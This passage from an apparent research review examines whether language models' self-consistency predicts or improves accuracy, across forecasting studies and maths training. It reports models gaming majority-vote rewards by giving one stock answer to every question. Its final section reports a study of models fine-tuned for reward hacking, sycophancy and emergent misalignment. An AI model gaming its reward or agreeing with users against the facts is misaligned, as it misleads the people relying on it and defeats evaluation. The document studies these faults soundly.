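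Difficulty was the average success rate of all four models on a question, which put 132 questions in the easy group, 32 in the medium group and 36 in the hard group. The last column below averages the gaps within these groups, weighted by the number of questions in each:

| Model | Right when consistent | Right when inconsistent | Gap in points | Gap at equal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
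| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 33 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 18 | 7 |

More than half of each gap disappears. For GPT-5, 106 of the 141 consistent tasks were easy, compared with 8 of the 29 inconsistent ones. Tasks that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences (correlations from 0.50 to 0.74), since every extra step is another chance for two runs to diverge.

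The adjustment for difficulty may go too far. Each model's own success rate makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so the adjustment removes some of the accuracy differences that consistency is supposed to predict. The paper's own adjustment, which treats difficulty as a continuous scale, left a clear link for Gemini (a partial correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy), weak links for GPT-5 and Llama (both −0.16) and none for Claude (0.01).

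On hard questions, 52 of the 61 consistent results (85.2%) were marked wrong. A question counted as hard only if the models got it right less than 40% of the time on average, so most results on hard questions had to be wrong, whether consistent or not. The high error rate alone is therefore not strong evidence against trusting consistency, and it is more useful to compare consistent results with inconsistent ones. For three of the four models, inconsistent results on hard questions were right slightly more often, by 4 to 6 points.

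Even this reversal seems to come from the marking. About 30% of the 52 "wrong" results were right answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". That still leaves roughly 36 of the 61 consistent results wrong. If every model's right answer is marked wrong because of its form, an easy question is grouped with the hard ones, and models tend to answer easy questions consistently. Under a more lenient rule based on shared words, consistent results on hard questions were right more often for all four models, by 9 to 16 points.

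Consistency can help someone decide which answers to check even if it only reflects how hard the questions are. GPT-5, Claude and Llama each gave the same answer in all three runs on 54% to 62% of the questions. Those answers were right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. For Gemini, repeating the same steps was a better sign of accuracy than repeating the same answer. Its unanimous answers were right 73.4% of the time, only about one point more than its single runs, but the number of different action sequences it took was the best predictor of failure in the study, with an AUROC of 0.78.

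The reason consistency and accuracy go together matters when the mix of questions changes. A consistency score that predicts accuracy mainly by separating easy questions from hard ones will predict it less well on a set where every question is hard, even if the model is the same.

### How precise are the correlations?

A standard approximation gives a margin of error for a correlation r from n data points. It converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the results back. Applied to the forecasting studies, it gives these 95% ranges:

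| Correlation with Brier score | Data points | Estimate | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrews and Sarkar, stock returns | 15 | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Paleka and colleagues, all checks, market questions | 14 | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Paleka and colleagues, all checks, news questions | 12 | 0.49 | −0.12 to 0.83 |
| Paleka and colleagues, ExpEvidence alone, market questions | 14 | 0.20 | −0.37 to 0.66 |

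The first three ranges overlap, so the two studies could have found different numbers even if the underlying link was equally strong in both. Paleka and colleagues' ranges are too narrow because their 14 forecasters came from only eight models. With eight independent data points, the range for 0.62 would be −0.15 to 0.92.

Within-model studies have far more data, so chance explains less of their variation. GPT-4.1's correlation on science questions was 0.20, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.33, and even 0.33 is weak. Ding estimates that this correlation was between 0.03 and 0.31 lower than mini's on the same questions. He chose this comparison after seeing earlier results, so that range may be somewhat too narrow.

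### The best of ten checks

Choosing the best result after the fact also inflates correlations, and Cond's 0.92 was the highest of the 20 that Paleka and colleagues reported for single checks on market questions. Chance alone can't plausibly produce a correlation that high, though. If ten independent checks had no real link to accuracy, the highest of their correlations across 14 forecasters would average about 0.43 and exceed 0.65 about one time in 20.

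Chance could still have exaggerated a real link. If all ten checks had a true correlation of 0.6, the highest measured correlation would average about 0.82, and the check that produced it would tend to score lower on new data. Chance probably explains part of the drop in Cond's correlation, to 0.71, on the news questions. The best estimate of the correlation for a new group of forecasters is therefore below 0.92.

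### A narrow range hides a link

The same relationship can produce a correlation of 0.9 in one group and 0.2 in another if the second group is more uniform. Suppose accuracy rises steadily with consistency, with the same amount of random scatter at every level, and the correlation in a varied group of models is 0.9. In groups where consistency varies less, the correlation would be:

| Spread in consistency, compared with the varied group | Correlation |
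| --- | --- |
| The same | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.46 |
| A tenth | 0.20 |

A high correlation among models that range from poor to excellent is weak evidence that the score would separate the five best. Excluding weak forecasters, as Paleka and colleagues did, can lower a correlation because it narrows the range of accuracy.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy depends on how much the models' scores differ relative to the noise. The Brier scores of the 15 models tested by Andrews and Sarkar differed by at most 0.019, which would normally make a high correlation hard to find. But their consistency differed a hundredfold. All the models also forecast the same returns, so a surprising day tended to raise or lower their Brier scores together and probably changed their ranking less than if each model had answered different questions.

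Within a single model, even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If self-consistency is calibrated and a share m of the majority answers are right, Pearson's correlation between self-consistency and being right is

(standard deviation of self-consistency) / √(m(1 − m)).

Two calibrated models can both have majority answers that are right 80% of the time, yet differ in how strongly self-consistency correlates with accuracy. If the first model has a self-consistency of 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, the score's standard deviation is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.5. If the second has 0.85 on half and 0.75 on the rest, the correlation is only 0.125, because its score hardly differs from one question to another.

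Consistency scores often have a narrow range because most of them are near the maximum. GPT-4.1's samples on science questions usually agreed, which left little room for right answers to score higher than wrong ones. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude completed 155 of the 200 tasks consistently, and on easy tasks it was right more than 90% of the time whether its runs matched or not. The paper attributes Claude's near-zero partial correlation to this lack of variation. The correlation may also be low because 61% of Claude's errors were on consistent tasks, compared with 25% of Llama's.

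### Are coherent people more accurate?

Research on human judgment has produced mixed results too. *How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that most earlier studies found a weak link between coherence and accuracy. A possible exception involved experienced golfers on a putting task, whose accuracy correlated strongly with a measure that combined consistency with the ability to tell different cases apart. That ability may be important because someone who gives the same answer every time is perfectly consistent without telling any cases apart.

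*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* points out that perfectly accurate estimates must also be coherent, so the two are related. As in models, the link runs only one way, so people can be coherent and wrong. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that coherence can be a sign of correct knowledge, but that giving more weight to coherent people sometimes made a group's combined judgment less accurate, especially when the weights strongly favoured the most coherent members.

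## Does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

Making a model more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In one forecasting experiment, a language model removed every contradiction it was told about, and its forecasts got worse. On maths problems, models rewarded for giving consistent answers improved at first, but some then learned to give the same wrong answer to every problem.

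These experiments test whether the consistency score still predicts accuracy when developers try to raise it. The correlations in earlier sections come mostly from models that nobody had tried to make more consistent. A developer can raise the score by improving the model's knowledge, but also by removing contradictions without making the answers more accurate. If the score rises and accuracy doesn't, a correlation measured beforehand is no longer a reliable way to estimate the model's accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

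### Prompting for one check

Fluri and colleagues used prompts as an easier substitute for training. They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to first write out the opposite of the question and then answer both, so that the model should reason about the same pair whichever question it receives. The table gives the share of strong violations (above 0.2) before and after this change to the prompt. The Bayes' rule check requires the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, to equal the chance of B given A, times the chance of A.

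| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, with the opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with the opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

GPT-4 clearly improved on negation, going from about 19 failures in 175 pairs to 5. Its paraphrase failures rose from 13 to 18 out of 104, and its failures on Bayes' rule rose from 30 to 35 out of 51, but both increases could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that the gain didn't spread to other checks, but it doesn't show that performance on them got worse. A second prompt, meant to help with paraphrases, told the models to restate each question in a standard form and answer that version. It didn't help, and GPT-4 failed 14.4% of the paraphrases.

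The predicted events had not happened yet, so Fluri et al. couldn't measure accuracy. They wanted to know whether fixing a model's failures on some consistency checks also fixes its failures on others, because developers can only train on a finite list of checks.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues did measure accuracy. They built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that wraps around an existing forecaster and repairs its answers. To answer a question, it

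1. generates related questions for a chosen check, such as the question's negation;
2. asks the underlying forecaster for a probability for each one;
3. finds the prices that a bettor would choose to guarantee the largest profit against those probabilities, which are themselves consistent; and
4. returns the new price for the original question.

This procedure doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts. Suppose the base forecaster gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. When ArbitrageForecaster is given the original question, it compares it with the first paraphrase and returns about 55%. When it is given the first paraphrase, it generates the second and returns about 65%. The two answers are still about 10 percentage points apart because each call reconciled a different pair. Negation avoids this problem because the negation of a negation is the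 original question, so both calls reconcile the same pair.

One remedy is to apply the program to its own output, so that each repair starts from forecasts it has already repaired. If a check involves two questions, each extra level of repair doubles the number of forecasts needed, to 16 at four levels. Because the number grows so quickly, Paleka and his co-authors tested only three checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying forecaster.

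The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, especially negation, and more levels of repair helped further. Repairing for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the repairs did not reliably improve the Brier score or consistency on other checks. Paleka and his co-authors conclude that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to score well without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary pick the checks that the model is most likely to fail.

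### Reconciling forecasts with their reasons

Yuan and colleagues made the most successful attempt so far, improving both consistency and accuracy. They started from GPT-5.1 with web search and questions from ForecastBench. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related ones: its complement, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen (where possible), and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Clusters averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately and explained its reasoning.

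A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole cluster, with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning, and answered yes or no to each question. The new forecast was its probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". Qwen's training target gave nearly equal weight to the Brier score on the original questions, the size of the violations, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

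The test set contained 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics, and each group counted for half of the result. All the questions appeared after Qwen's release. Averaged over three training runs, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the type.

The training target included accuracy, so these results alone can't show that consistency improved the forecasts. The comparisons with other methods are more useful. In the table, negative numbers are improvements, and "sum-to-one" covers complements and sets of alternatives.

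| Method | Brier score | Sum-to-one violations | Ordering violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained on ten runs of one question, not a cluster | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of Qwen | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection onto the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
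| Trained without the reasoning text | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Shrinking forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of consistency. Adding the penalty removed many more violations but left accuracy essentially unchanged (the small difference is well within chance). Training for accuracy alone, without the penalty, still removed about half of the sum-to-one violations. Andrews cites a similar result from other researchers, whose forecaster became less exploitable when trained on outcomes alone.

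The reasoning text mattered far more. Without it, the trained model removed nearly as many violations, but its accuracy gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasons behind two conflicting probabilities may help show which one to trust. For example, one election forecast might rest on recent polls and the other on how the party chooses its candidate.

When GPT-5.1 was given the probabilities and the rules but not the reasoning, and had to satisfy every rule, it removed all the violations, but its Brier score got 4.0% worse. When it was given the reasoning and didn't have to satisfy every rule, it left most violations in place, and its Brier score improved by 5.8%. The two prompts differed in several ways, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

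Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between the improvement in the Brier score and the reduction in sum-to-one violations is only about 0.08. Researchers chose these methods for comparison rather than sampling them at random, so the exact figure means little. But choosing the method with the fewest violations would have meant using either projection or the method with the worst forecasts in the table.

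### Where the guaranteed gain goes

As shown earlier, projection always improves a set's total Brier score, but its gain of 2.8% looks small compared with the improvement the violations seem to imply. Yuan and her co-authors define the negation error as the average of (p + q − 1)², where p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its complement. This is the δ² of the earlier proof, so projection is guaranteed to improve the pair's mean Brier score by a quarter of it. The measured error was 0.0468, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.0117. The original questions scored 0.1517 and the complements 0.1765, which makes that improvement about 7% of their average score of 0.1641.

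The two numbers don't conflict, because the 7% applies to both questions in a pair and the 2.8% only to the original one. Repairing a pair gives both forecasts the same squared error, which averages

0.1641 − 0.0117 = 0.1524.

That is slightly worse than the 0.1517 that GPT-5.1 scored on the original questions without repair. Its forecasts for the complements were less accurate, so averaging the two made its forecasts for the original questions worse. Almost all of the guaranteed gain would have been on the complements, which were included only to check consistency.

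The full projection also used the sets of alternatives and the ordering rules, and reached 0.1474. The forecasts for the complements must have scored the same, which is an improvement of about 16% for the complements and 2.8% for the original questions. These figures are approximate because seven of the 1,587 questions had no approved complement. ArbitrageForecaster also returns only the forecast for the original question, which may be one reason its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

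### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Forecasting studies have mostly adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent. In maths, researchers have instead trained models to give consistent answers, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Normally an answer earns a reward if it matches the answer key. Without a key, the model can answer each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns the reward.

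Making a model more consistent often makes it much more accurate. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested this on 42 combinations of models and benchmarks by training on the test questions without their answers. Accuracy rose by 20.4 percentage points on average, and by 21.7 with their own method, which scores the answers as a connected group instead of counting votes.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared majority rewards with rewards from an answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. At its best, the model trained on its own majority answers was about twice as accurate as before. With two of the three training sets, it was as accurate as the model trained with the key.

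On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the key kept improving. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. Shafayat and his co-authors point out that this is an optimal solution, since a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Dragonevskiy's small models, trained to avoid exploitable probabilities, had failed in much the same way.

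*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to every problem. In a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried to prevent the collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DAPO and varied four training settings, including the number of answers per question. The settings affected when accuracy fell, but it eventually fell in nearly all the runs. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Before that, training on majority rewards had worked as well as training on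 the answer key, and sometimes better.

Accuracy can also stop improving without a collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a run on the 2024 AIME problems in which agreement rose much faster than it did when the true answers were used, then reached its maximum. Accuracy stopped improving at around step 125.

These runs show why self-consistency can mislead evaluators comparing versions of the same model. Early in training, agreement and accuracy rise together, but later agreement keeps rising as accuracy falls. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would pick a version from after accuracy collapsed.

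### Why the majority gets stronger

He and colleagues derive what majority rewards do to a single question. Suppose a share p of the model's answers match the majority. If each round of training ran until it could improve the reward no further, subject to a penalty β for moving away from the previous version of the model, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) every round. If that factor is 3, a majority answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. In practice, each round takes only a single step, so the share rises by less each time.

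The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right, so the model becomes almost perfectly consistent either way. If the majority answer is right, the chance that a single sample is right rises from 40% to 95%. If the majority answer is wrong and that chance starts at 30%, it falls below 3%.

The formula assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which may fail when two answers are close. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong from errors caused by too few samples. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among 16 samples picks the wrong one about 35% of the time (splitting ties evenly). More samples would fix this second kind of error but not the first. An answer that wins an early vote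 by chance can also keep winning, because training makes it more common. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the training as a race between the leading answers in which the winner becomes locked in.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most probable.

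### How wrong votes can still teach

Training with majority rewards can improve a model's majority answers, so it must do more than strengthen the answer the model already gives most often to each question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on 500 maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%.

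Their explanation is that training adds up the adjustments from a large batch of questions and applies the total to the whole model. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong majority answer therefore does little to worsen the model's answers to that question, and it matters only if many wrong answers push the model in the same direction.

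In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustments from training on wrong majority answers largely cancelled out in a big batch, because they were about as unrelated to each other as adjustments from random rewards. The adjustments from right answers shared a direction, so they added up. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

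Wilson and his co-authors also prove that random mistakes in the rewards shrink the expected update without changing its direction. Flipping a share ε of the rewards at random multiplies the update's size by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% leaves it 40% as large. When they flipped the same share by applying a rule based on response length to every question, the update no longer kept its original direction.

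Errors with a common source do harm here, while errors that affect only single questions are fairly harmless, even if there are many of them. The same distinction determines how much a consistency check can catch. Wilson and his co-authors expect majority rewards to fail on widespread misconceptions, and also when training returns to the same questions until errors build up. Their result holds for one update at a time, but over a full run the model trained with the answer key still ended up ahead.

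The link between questions may also cause the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that collapse is more severe with larger training sets and with models whose answers initially vary more. In one set of experiments, removing a direction shared by all the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. In a full network, though, the instability moved to another shared direction. He and colleagues likewise found that training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong.

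Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. That works, but the method was supposed to make known answers unnecessary. In their experiments, the model's output moved sharply away from the original model's just as accuracy began to fall. A developer might instead watch for such a jump, which doesn't require an answer key, though nobody has shown here that it would give enough warning.

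Most of these experiments trained small models on maths problems that each have one short answer. A model of any size would earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, but larger models may take longer to learn this, or may learn a different way to earn it.

### Should developers train for consistency?

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to give consistent answers. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalize faults that show up only when someone compares answers. One such fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. An answer that supports a user's opinion can look reasonable until the same model gives the opposite answer to someone with the opposite opinion.

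They propose adding a consistency term to the usual training target:

usual target + λ × (average consistency of related answers),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Their main practical argument is that judging whether two answers conflict is much easier than writing a correct answer, so language models could do the judging at scale. Andrews makes a similar proposal for probabilities, with the guaranteed betting profit as the penalty.

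Neither proposal relies on consistency alone. Pres and his co-authors accept that a model could satisfy the consistency term by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other, and that the term might make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility. They therefore want to combine it with training for helpfulness, or with limits on how far the model may drift. Andrews also wants his penalty used alongside other training signals. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that is close to what both proposals describe, the consistency term made forecasts more coherent without making them less accurate. More coherent forecasts may be useful to someone who needs to act on several related ones at once.

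Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already have a fault. They fine-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some kinds trained a model on answers it had picked or revised itself. Others trained it to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one.

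Across all seven methods, reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task) fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general, fell in 72% of runs, and sycophancy fell in only 25%. One method from the second group matched the model's internal activations on the two prompts. It cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

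The sycophancy test also measures accuracy. For example, a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), and the model fails if it agrees. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that consistency training reinforces, while reward hacking takes many forms that the training tends to remove. In a comparison of training answers written by two models, the reward hacking answers differed about ten times as much as the sycophancy answers.

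Consistency may explain only part of the improvements. When Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer per prompt that the model itself had generated, without any selection, reward hacking and emergent misalignment also fell. Sycophancy hardly changed, which suggests that selecting or revising answers made it worse.

The harm also depended on the starting model. Among the Llama models compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base versions but had almost no effect on the versions already trained as assistants. Earlier researchers had used the activation method to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with ordinary models, which usually gave sound answers to neutral prompts. Africa and Mani's own models had already learned to be sycophantic, so the answers they were trained to repeat were often sycophantic too.
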